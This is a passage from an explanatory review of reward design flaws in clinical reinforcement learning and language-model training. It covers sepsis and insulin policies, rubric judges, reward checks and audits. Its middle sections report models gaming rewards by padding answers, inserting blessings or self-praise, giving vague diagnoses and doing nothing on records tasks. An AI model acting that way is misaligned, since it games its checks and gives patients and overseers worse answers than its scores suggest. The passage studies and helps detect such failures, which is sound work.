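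With the original timing, both Q-learning algorithms did much better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on unprocessed data. Two-hour windows reduced performance less, but no policy trained on them beat the simulated clinician. When behavioural cloning was trained on windowed data, nearly every simulated stay ended early because of extreme glucose.

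Retrospective evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on past records to predict a new policy's return. For policies trained on windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the version with the original timing. A hospital that relied on the inflated estimates could have started a trial of a policy that was worse than its own doctors.

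The ten-minute version contains no averages, so it cannot reverse the order of a reading and the response to it. Its retrospective estimates were also fairly accurate, which suggests that the averaging caused the false optimism. Policies trained on the ten-minute version still performed poorly, with only a modest improvement over the clinician for implicit Q-learning. They had learned to expect a chance to adjust the insulin every ten minutes, and a dose meant for ten minutes can be dangerous if it continues for two hours.

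The final test used only six of the trial's 30 virtual patients, because 18 supplied training data and six helped with tuning. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator records far fewer measurements than a hospital does, so a policy has less information to make up for what averaging removes. Their random intervals also don't depend on how ill the patient is, whereas a real nurse returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. They did not test an algorithm that, like the AI Clinician, first builds a model of how patients respond.

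The design also makes it hard to say how much of the damage came from reversed order. The average gap between decisions was 65 minutes, so a four-hour window merged between three and four decisions on average. The researchers tested the policies at intervals of ten minutes to two hours, but never at the four-hour intervals some of them were trained on. A policy trained on four-hour windows may have failed partly because it was acting far more often than it had learned to. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the combined effect of binning in this simulator, and applying it to sepsis would be a mistake.

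### Keeping the original timing

Frost and colleagues recommend learning from decisions at the times when they occurred. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already proposed this kind of approach, pointing out that decisions in healthcare do not come at fixed intervals. In a *semi-Markov* model, each action lasts until the next decision, and the discount depends on the time that has passed. The value of an action is then estimated as

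r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected while the action lasts, Δt is its duration and V(s′) is the expected return from the next decision onwards. With ten-minute units and a γ of 0.99, a decision 20 minutes away has a discount of 0.98, and one an hour away has a discount of 0.94.

This removes the need for windows, but it requires a record of when each decision was made. The simulator records every decision, including those to leave the dose alone. In a hospital, a nurse may look at a glucose reading, judge that the drip is fine and write nothing down. An algorithm that counts only dose changes will miss these decisions, which are presumably most common when patients are stable.

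### One, two, four and eight hours

A less drastic remedy is to shorten the windows. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using the corrected pairing and records of 18,377 intensive care stays. They trained a policy at each step length, then tested each policy on data processed at all four lengths. A policy tested on shorter steps than its own repeated each dose until its own step ended.

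These results are for policies trained with a fixed estimate of what clinicians would do. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so each score can be read as an estimated survival rate. The clinicians scored 94.1.

| Steps in the test data | One-hour policy | Two-hour policy | Four-hour policy | Eight-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Two hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
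| Four hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Eight hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. Only the two-hour policy scored above the clinicians in every row, and it barely did so in the last row. The advantage is slight relative to the uncertainty, because the plausible range around most scores is about four points wide, larger than most of the differences.

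The highest score in the table, 97.6 for the four-hour policy, is also the least reliable. As in the AI Clinician's evaluation, patients whose treatment happened to match the policy count most, and for this score the weighted data were equivalent to only about 26 patients, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays. On eight-hour data, the same policy's score was based on the equivalent of 311 patients. Shorter steps represent care more faithfully, but they make the estimate of a policy's quality less certain because they create more decisions on which the policy and doctor can disagree.

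The ranking also depended on the training method. When a neural network learned the clinicians' habits alongside the policy, the two-hour policy scored below the clinicians in three of the four tests, and the four-hour policy had the highest score on eight-hour data. All these scores come from past records, a kind of evidence that was misleading in the insulin simulator. Sun and Tang also note that their policies' treatment choices differ substantially from clinicians', which may limit the policies' clinical use.

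### Convention or defect

If about 80% of studies take the state and the action from the same window, a programmer who follows the field's usual practice will repeat the error. The code may then match its written description exactly, so one could argue that the pairing is part of the specification and that it looks like a defect only in hindsight.

This is a weak argument for misalignment. Anyone who builds a treatment policy intends it to act on what is known at the time, even if the methods section doesn't say so. When a policy is choosing a dose, no hospital could give it blood pressure readings from two hours after that dose. An engineer can reject pairing the dose with those later readings without judging what is good for patients, which suggests that the pairing is an implementation defect.

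The length of the time step is harder to classify. Komorowski and colleagues openly chose four hours as a compromise, and a hospital might reasonably want new advice every four hours. The specification should state how long a patient can safely wait for the next recommendation, because that is a clinical question.

However, choosing that schedule does not make the records suitable for it, because the doctors in the records did not wait for the end of a window before acting. Even if a hospital used the policy only at 08:00, 12:00 and 16:00, the policy would have learned from a table in which some vasopressors seem to come before the fall in blood pressure that prompted them. Clinicians can decide how often they want a recommendation, but the developers still have to show that the data can support one at those times. Readers cannot check this from a statement that the developers "aggregated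 the data into four-hour steps". The developers would need to report when the last measurement in each state and the first dose in each action took place, and how often something important happened in between.

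## Language models as clinical decision-makers

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses, and its designers could state its reward in one line. A language model's action is a piece of text, such as advice to a parent to take a child to hospital, an order in the records system, or another question for the patient. There is no simple way to measure whether such a text was good advice, so developers may instead write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, or a program that checks the result. They may also give the model written instructions to follow, such as a hospital protocol.

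### How rubric-based training works

Training starts with a question, such as a message from a patient with chest pain, and a rubric for that question. The model writes several answers. A second language model, the *judge*, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. A program then turns those decisions into a reward, usually a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Some rubrics also subtract points for things an answer should avoid. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average for that question, and this repeats over thousands of questions.

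A rubric can score a dangerous answer above a safer one even when the most important item has more than three times the weight of any other. Suppose an answer to the patient with chest pain gets 10 points for saying to call an ambulance and 3 points each for naming warning signs, listing possible causes, suggesting a symptom diary, recommending a follow-up appointment and giving advice on diet. An answer that says to call an ambulance and names the warning signs gets 13 of the 25 points, or 0.52. An answer that includes the five smaller items but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 15 points, or 0.60.

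### A wrong judge and an incomplete rubric

A model can also gain reward because the judge misapplies the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from flaws in the rubric itself. They trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then used the same rubrics to grade its answers to test questions.

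At regular intervals during training, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise point. These errors resemble implementation defects, since the written criteria may be sound and a better judge removes many of the errors.

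Training with a stronger judge did not improve the answers overall. Three checkers compared the trained model with its untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

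Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics include too little about what to avoid. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. This is understandable, because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. But they trained each version only once and describe the evidence for their explanation as correlational.

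### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. The study trained small models on medical rubrics and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. It measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria for each question, like those rewarded in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria, kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

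Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The reward favoured such answers before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

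Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. In the chest pain example, suppose the ambulance and the warning signs form one group and the other four items form another. The safe answer still scores 0.52, but the dangerous one drops from 0.60 to 0.48. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the smaller model's training.

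| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. Changing how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum is part of the problem. But even the best of these models was far less appropriate than the untrained one. ProRubric still rewards added material. In the example, adding the diary, the diet and the rest can raise the safe answer's score from 0.52 to 1. One would expect the remaining loss if Mahmoud and colleagues are also right that rubrics rarely penalise padding.

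Training the model to copy good answers supplied with the same rubrics did better than any of these rewards. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. However, the model trained this way lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.

Language models assigned all these scores to text written by other language models. The physicians' criteria make the appropriateness score more credible, but no physician graded the trained models' answers for that score, and no patient acted on those answers.

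### Kind words and vague diagnoses

Judges may also reward a pleasant manner. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interview simulated patients and scored every turn on eight qualities, including empathy and clarity. With a reward like this, a model could gain points by repeating a sympathetic phrase in every turn, even if it learned nothing about the patient.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences to test how readily a model exploits them. In one experiment with medical questions, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a phrase of blessing. In another, it earned the bonus for praising itself. In each case, the model learned the rewarded behavior. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but only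 to 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, and lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

The model learned the blessings sooner. Wang and colleagues found that a preference was easier to discover when the behaviour it rewarded was already common in good answers, as kind words probably are. Because they planted the preferences, the experiment does not show how common such flaws are in ordinary judges. On the medical questions, the model never learned to exploit a planted preference for a particular format.

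Lai and colleagues' reward prevents kindness from making up for dangerous advice. A turn that fails on safety scores −1 regardless of its other qualities, and faulty reasoning or inaccurate information brings −0.75. Empty kindness can still earn points, because a harmless phrase triggers no penalty.

A model can exploit a judge by giving diagnoses vague enough to match the correct one, rather than by appealing to the judge's preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases to list possible diagnoses and request further tests. A judge compared the list with the correct diagnosis, and the reward was highest when that diagnosis came first in a short list. At the initial stage, the reward was 0.73 if the correct diagnosis came first in a list of three and 0.21 if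 it came second.

Models could gain reward by naming broad categories, which the judge accepted as a match for many different diseases. Models also added rare diseases to every case, and some of the suggested diagnoses were impossible for a patient of that sex. The revised reward included a penalty for contradictions and a test for vagueness. The test uses the lists, found in many published cases, of similar diseases that the doctors considered and rejected. If the model's diagnosis also matches most of the rejected diseases, it is too vague to earn credit. However, only 384 of the training cases came with such a list.

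### A records task that rewarded doing nothing

A program that grades results can reward a shortcut, even though kind wording doesn't affect its scores. MedAgentBench tests language models on tasks in a copy of a hospital's electronic records. In one type of task, the model looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a replacement if it is too low. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran a program that ended all 600 tasks immediately without opening a record. It passed 41.7% of them, because many patients needed no action. When the researchers trained a small language model on the tasks, it settled on inaction within 200 training steps and passed none of the tasks that required an order.

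The researchers call this reward hacking, but inaction did not earn the highest reward. A model that treated every patient correctly could have passed far more than 41.7% of the tasks. The failure is more like that of Jueng's learner, which settled for a nearby pit and never found the more valuable goal. The untrained model could not do many of the task types at all, so doing nothing was probably the best policy it could find.

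Mantravadi and colleagues removed many of the cases that needed no action, which cut the pass rate for doing nothing to 8.9%. They also penalised the model for finishing without looking at the record and for placing unnecessary orders. Training with the new tasks and reward raised the model's pass rate only from 16.6% to 18.2%. Training on worked examples raised it to 34.1%, partly because some orders need an exact code that a model is very unlikely to guess.

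Of the 508 tasks in the new mix, 463 require action, so a model that orders treatment too readily would lose little on the overall score. Reporting separate pass rates for the two types of task avoids this problem. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, passed 93.3% of the tasks that needed no action and 77.3% of those that did.

The checking program also had an ordinary implementation error. For tasks about overdue scans, it compared old records with the current date, so when run in 2025 or 2026 it wrongly classed 4 of 30 tasks as needing action.

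### Stopping before asking enough

Doctors rarely have all the facts at the start, so a model that makes clinical decisions also has to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three simulated tasks: reviewing requests for repeat medication, investigating acute symptoms and adjusting doses. Before choosing an action, the model could request findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every case.

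The study compared two main kinds of reward. An *outcome reward* scores the final action and subtracts a penalty for the questions asked. A *dense reward* adds credit for each question that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition.

Training on the outcome reward often raised the average score by making the model ask fewer questions, sometimes only one. In the diagnostic task, performance on high-risk cases collapsed in some training runs. The dense reward improved the overall result in all three runs without this collapse. For one simulated patient with abdominal pain who needed emergency treatment, the best policy requested four findings before acting. The model trained with the dense reward also acted after four findings, while the model trained on outcomes acted after one. Murphy and Saenz chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

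The average score can hide the danger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have an emergency, a correct action scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.05.

| Policy | Emergencies missed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone four questions | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Ask everyone one question | 5 of 5 | 0.90 |
| Ask one question, and three more if the answer is worrying | 0 of 5 | 0.94 |

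The reward ranks the best policy highest, but it also ranks the dangerous policy above the cautious one. A missed emergency would have to score below −2 to reverse that ranking. A model that starts out cautious can therefore gain reward by dropping questions for everyone. This may have happened when Murphy and Saenz used reinforcement learning to further train a model that had already learned careful questioning from examples. Its average score rose, but it did worse on high-risk cases.

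Dense rewards also have drawbacks. In the dosing task, the model asked too few questions when it got too little credit for them and too many when it got too much. Another version of the training separated exploring from deciding. The model trained this way did best on high-risk cases at one point, but it had lost that advantage by the end, and it asked patients with minor problems too many questions.

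The study shows that a rising average can conceal this kind of failure, but the diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases, too few to estimate how often the failure would occur. The patients were also simulated and always gave clear answers.

### Written instructions with gaps

Many language models work from written instructions without further training. Those instructions are then the specification, and they can have gaps or be ambiguous. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy an organisation wrote down from the policy it requires. A model makes an *execution failure* when it breaks the written policy, for instance by overlooking a rule. It makes an *alignment failure* when it follows the written policy but still does something the organisation does not want. This definition is narrower than one that covers any behaviour that goes against people's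 intentions.

Choi and colleagues studied simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, as did Cao (2026) in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. Cao defines a *policy loophole* as a point where the rules allow more than one defensible action, and sorts loopholes into five categories. The examples in the table are invented, but hospital protocols could easily have the same gaps.

| Category | Meaning | Example from a potassium protocol |
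|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The rules do not mention the situation | Nothing covers patients on dialysis |
| Silence at the edge | A rule covers the topic but omits a boundary case | It says what to do above 3.5 and below 3.5, but not at 3.5 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules contradict each other | "Treat every low result" and "give no potassium in kidney failure" |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a term that nobody defined | It applies only to "stable" patients |
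| Compositional ambiguity | Nobody said whether two permitted steps may follow each other | It limits each dose and allows repeats, but sets no daily total |

To find loopholes, Cao first reads each clause without looking at how any model behaved. Cao checks whether the clause covers the situation, handles boundary cases and fits with the other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. When a model has failed a task, Cao attributes the failure to a loophole rather than a reasoning error only if the model relied on a specific clause, that clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent person could reasonably have made the same decision.

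Loopholes affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three language models succeeded on 37% of their attempts at those tasks and 51% at the others. The shop's rules also had gaps, but none affected the results, because its software rejected invalid orders regardless of the model's output. Hospitals could use the same protection for some rules. For example, a prescribing system that rejects doses above the daily maximum would close the last gap in the table without a change to the protocol. Cao admits that two domains are too few to separate the effect of the software from that of simpler rules.

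Choi and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure with *sister tasks*. They strip a failed task down to the disputed rule, repeat it with a different customer, and add distractions in a third version. If a model fails even the simplest version, the difficulty of the original task probably does not explain the failure. They also built a system in which a model keeps notes on how to interpret each rule and revises them after feedback from a developer. On tasks with specification gaps, the system achieved up to 82% of the improvement produced by human-written clarifications. Earlier methods for learning from experience almost always failed because they treated the written rules as correct.

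The two studies disagree about one of the airline's rules. The rule offers compensation to a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the flight. Choi and colleagues accept the benchmark's answer that a customer who changes nothing should also get compensation, and conclude that the written rule is wrong. Cao regards that answer as one annotator's reading and thinks a model could defensibly refuse compensation. Feedback can teach a model which reading somebody prefers, whether or not that person has the authority to choose. In a hospital, a developer who corrects a model's reading of a dosing protocol may be making a clinical decision.

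### Reminders to put safety first

A written instruction may also be dangerous even when it is complete and clear. A study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether a short reminder would make language models less likely to follow such an instruction. According to *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), the researchers gave 20 models 601 prepared cases and asked them to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. They wrote 501 of the cases as variants of 50 templates and drew the other 100 from a database of hospital records. The reminders encouraged the models to verify a request that conflicted with safety or refer it to someone else.

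Adding a few words reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, the model gave the same type of answer every time in 80.4% of the sets, and some of the other sets included both safe and harmful choices. A single good answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the same request safely again.

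The researchers describe their study, published in *Communications Medicine*, as a proof of concept. It did not measure injuries, treatment outcomes or how often models make harmful decisions in a working hospital. A hospital would also need to know how often a reminder causes a model to flag a good order, because a model that referred everything to a doctor would make no harmful choices but would save no time.

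### Safe advice and unchanged care

Trials with real patients can produce different results from tests on prepared text. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned groups, rather than individual patients, to care with or without a language model advising the clinician. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. They rated 91.8% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters and partly in 57.3%.

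Despite this, the trial found no evidence that the adviser affected correct antibiotic use or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The estimates do not rule out sizeable effects in either direction. The odds of correct antibiotic use with the adviser could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5 times the odds without it. The experts' ratings suggest that most of the advice was sound, but they cannot show whether patients received better treatment because of it.

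## Finding the gap by examining rewards and behaviour

Developers can find many flaws before a policy reaches trials with patients. They can check how the reward ranks different courses of treatment, which doesn't require a trained policy, or examine what a policy recommends for particular patients. Each check can miss flaws that the other finds, so it is worth doing both.

### Sanity checks for driving rewards

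*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight quick checks for a reward and applied them to published research on learned driving. Four reveal definite faults, such as a ranking that nearly everyone would disagree with or a tolerance for risk that people would reject. The other four give warnings, for example that the reward leaves something out or counts the same thing twice.

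To check the ranking, Knox and colleagues calculated the score for two trips. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could do this for nine published rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress, if the points for half a journey exceed the penalty for crashing.

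The check on risk adds a third trip, in which the car arrives safely. It finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

If a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues converted this threshold into kilometres per crash for nine rewards and compared the results with the record of human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

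One of the nine was for a racing game, where that comparison is unfair. A small crash penalty also has a practical use early in training, when a learner that crashes constantly may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The same arithmetic applies to the AI Clinician when the choice is between certain survival with lasting dialysis and a gamble between full recovery, with probability p, and death. Both kinds of survival score 100 and death scores −100, so the two options are equal when 100 = 100p − 100(1 − p), which makes p equal to 1. Under this reward, no risk of death is worth taking to spare a patient dialysis, though some patients would accept a small one.

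These checks find only the flaws that somebody thinks to test for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can verify by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. That is a fair criticism of a general search for loopholes, but comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes only two sums, and most of the published rewards still failed that test.

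### Comparing two rankings of the same patients

A single pair of outcomes can show that a reward is wrong somewhere, but not how widely it departs from people's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one patient's stay. People rank a set of trajectories, the reward ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient is

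σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in people's judgement. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1.

Suppose clinicians rank four hypothetical patients by outcome, from A (best) to D (worst). One reward counts only survival, and the other gives a point for every hour that blood pressure stays above a target.

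| Patient | Course | Survival reward | Blood pressure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes home after 4 days | 100 | 80 |
| B | Survives after 9 days but needs lasting dialysis | 100 | 190 |
| C | Dies after 3 days, in comfort, as the patient wished | −100 | 30 |
| D | Dies after 12 days of treatment the patient did not want | −100 | 200 |

Four patients make six pairs. The survival reward ranks four pairs as the clinicians do and ties the other two, so its coefficient is 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82. The blood pressure reward ranks two pairs as the clinicians do and reverses the other four, so its coefficient is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. It does badly because it gives more points for a longer stay.

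The coefficient treats every reversal as equally serious. A reward that swapped only C and D would score (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A reward that swapped only B and C would get the same score, even though it would rank a death above a survival. Reviewers therefore need to see which pairs are reversed as well as the overall score.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose the better of two rewards for a simple grid game. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five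 who did not, though results varied widely within these small groups. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. The researchers then developed a way to learn a reward that maximises a smoothed version of the coefficient.

It is unclear how many patients clinicians would have to rank. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game the coefficient reliably predicted success only with a large enough set of preferences. Variety also matters, because routine stays cannot show how a reward treats rare ones. Clinicians may also disagree about the ranking, though they would probably agree more easily on which patient did better than on a dose.

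### Repairing a reward

Once developers know that a reward is wrong, they usually adjust it by hand and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to automate this. The designers' reward stays in place, and the method learns a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a trusted policy, and a neural network learns a correction to the reward from their comparisons. The fitting process discourages any change where the original reward agrees with people. If the two disagree, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one, because most known reward hacking involves bad behaviour that scores too highly.

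The earlier insulin example, with a cost of 20 per admission, shows why this takes more than one round. Giving no insulin costs 2.00 and the full dose costs 3.40. If the full dose is the trusted policy and doctors prefer it, the correction must add more than 1.40 to the cost of giving none. The reduced dose then has the lowest cost, 3.00, so doctors must compare it with the full dose in the next round. Because each round targets the flaw the learner would exploit next, the method needs fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward from scratch.

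In simulators of glucose control, a pandemic and road traffic, and in a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative and produced policies better than the trusted one. But a program, rather than doctors, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. A single run in the glucose simulator lasts 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days, and doctors might find it hard to compare two such records. Training for longer on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the simulated patients worse off, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

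### Reading simulated stays beside real charts

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code to look for faults in the policy itself. They selected patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then used the system's own model of how patients respond to simulate what would happen to them, and read the results alongside the patients' medical notes.

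One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. Her notes recorded signs of fluid in her lungs, and that much extra fluid would probably have made this worse.

Only six patients in that state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the survival rate were 92% with either treatment, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Their survival is therefore almost no evidence for the aggressive treatment, but the algorithm recommends it because it compares the averages, 100% and 92%, without accounting for sample size.

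Ji and colleagues also looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, an average of 6.4 times per state. The doctors' most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, yet the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. These states cover 26% of the recorded steps. The results suggest that at least part of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors comes from chance results in small samples. They do not explain the recommendations in the other states, and Ji and colleagues studied a reconstruction, not the exact policy that Komorowski and colleagues selected from 500 attempts.

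A second patient had lung cancer and died, but every simulated version of his stay ended in survival, sometimes after only four hours. The model predicted discharge too early because of how the data were processed. The code cut long records off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death at that point, as if the stay had ended there. Because the model did not track how many steps had passed, it predicted these artificial endings throughout the stay.

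The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, whereas doctors normally wean them off the drug and watch them for a while first. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on the drug, compared with 4.9% in the training records. The four-hour windows may have contributed, because the table records the highest dose in each window, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last window appears to have left while taking it.

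None of these three faults is in the reward, so the trajectory alignment coefficient would not have detected any of them. But inspection starts with surprising cases, so a policy that gave every patient slightly too much fluid might go unnoticed.

### When comfort care looks like treatment

Some patients with sepsis become so ill that they, their families and their doctors decide to stop trying to prolong life. Doctors then reduce or stop vasopressors and focus on comfort. The records show a very sick patient receiving less vasopressor, often with no note that the aim of care has changed. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the *palliative confounder*.

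Patients in comfort care can mislead a policy that imitates doctors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so a high level is a sign of poor circulation. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with moderately raised lactate receive a vasopressor dose of 0.30, and the other five are in comfort care and receive none. The average dose is 0.285. Of 100 patients with very high lactate, 60 receive 0.40 and 40 are in comfort care and receive none, so the average is 0.24. Doctors gave a higher dose to the sicker patients they were trying to save, but a model that learns the average dose will recommend less of the drug as lactate rises.

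Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients. According to Ji and colleagues, they removed patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the data window ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. A patient who died two days after the window ended would have stayed in the data.

Ren and Liao's *counterfactual clinical audit* tests for this by changing one measurement at a time. They set every lactate reading in the test patients' records to the same value and noted the treatment each policy recommended. They did this for 15 values, from low to extremely high. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so the researchers expected a sound policy to recommend more treatment as lactate rose.

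The audit covered two neural networks, MedDT and HCT-RL. MedDT was trained to copy doctors' doses and received the patient's earlier doses as input. HCT-RL did not receive earlier doses, and its training used outcomes as well as imitation and gave less weight to treatments that were very common in the records. As lactate rose, HCT-RL's recommended treatment increased at every level, by about 10% in total. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels and then partly recovered. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT. Yet MedDT had scored better on the usual measures, with a much smaller error in copying doctors and a slightly higher estimated value.

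In another test, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure, first on its own and then together with a faster heartbeat and rising lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three signs worsened, while MedDT made almost no distinction between the two cases. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for patients with all three signs than for those with only low blood pressure.

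This result is worrying, but the explanation is less certain than the behaviour. The records had no labels for comfort care, and Ren and Liao do not report retraining MedDT without those patients, which would test the explanation directly. The two networks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference helped. The dose results come from one training run of each network. A correlation of +1.00 means only that treatment rose at every step, and a 10% increase could still be far too small for a patient in severe shock.

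### Automatic detection of aberrant policies

Reading charts and designing audits takes expert time, so software that picks out the policies needing attention would help. Pan and colleagues tested this on 74 policies from their traffic and pandemic simulators, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. Their detectors measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from a trusted policy's at each step, and flagged the policies that differed most. One detector used the average difference over a run, and another used the range between the smallest and largest differences.

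The table shows how often each detector scored a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the junction | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed in place of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
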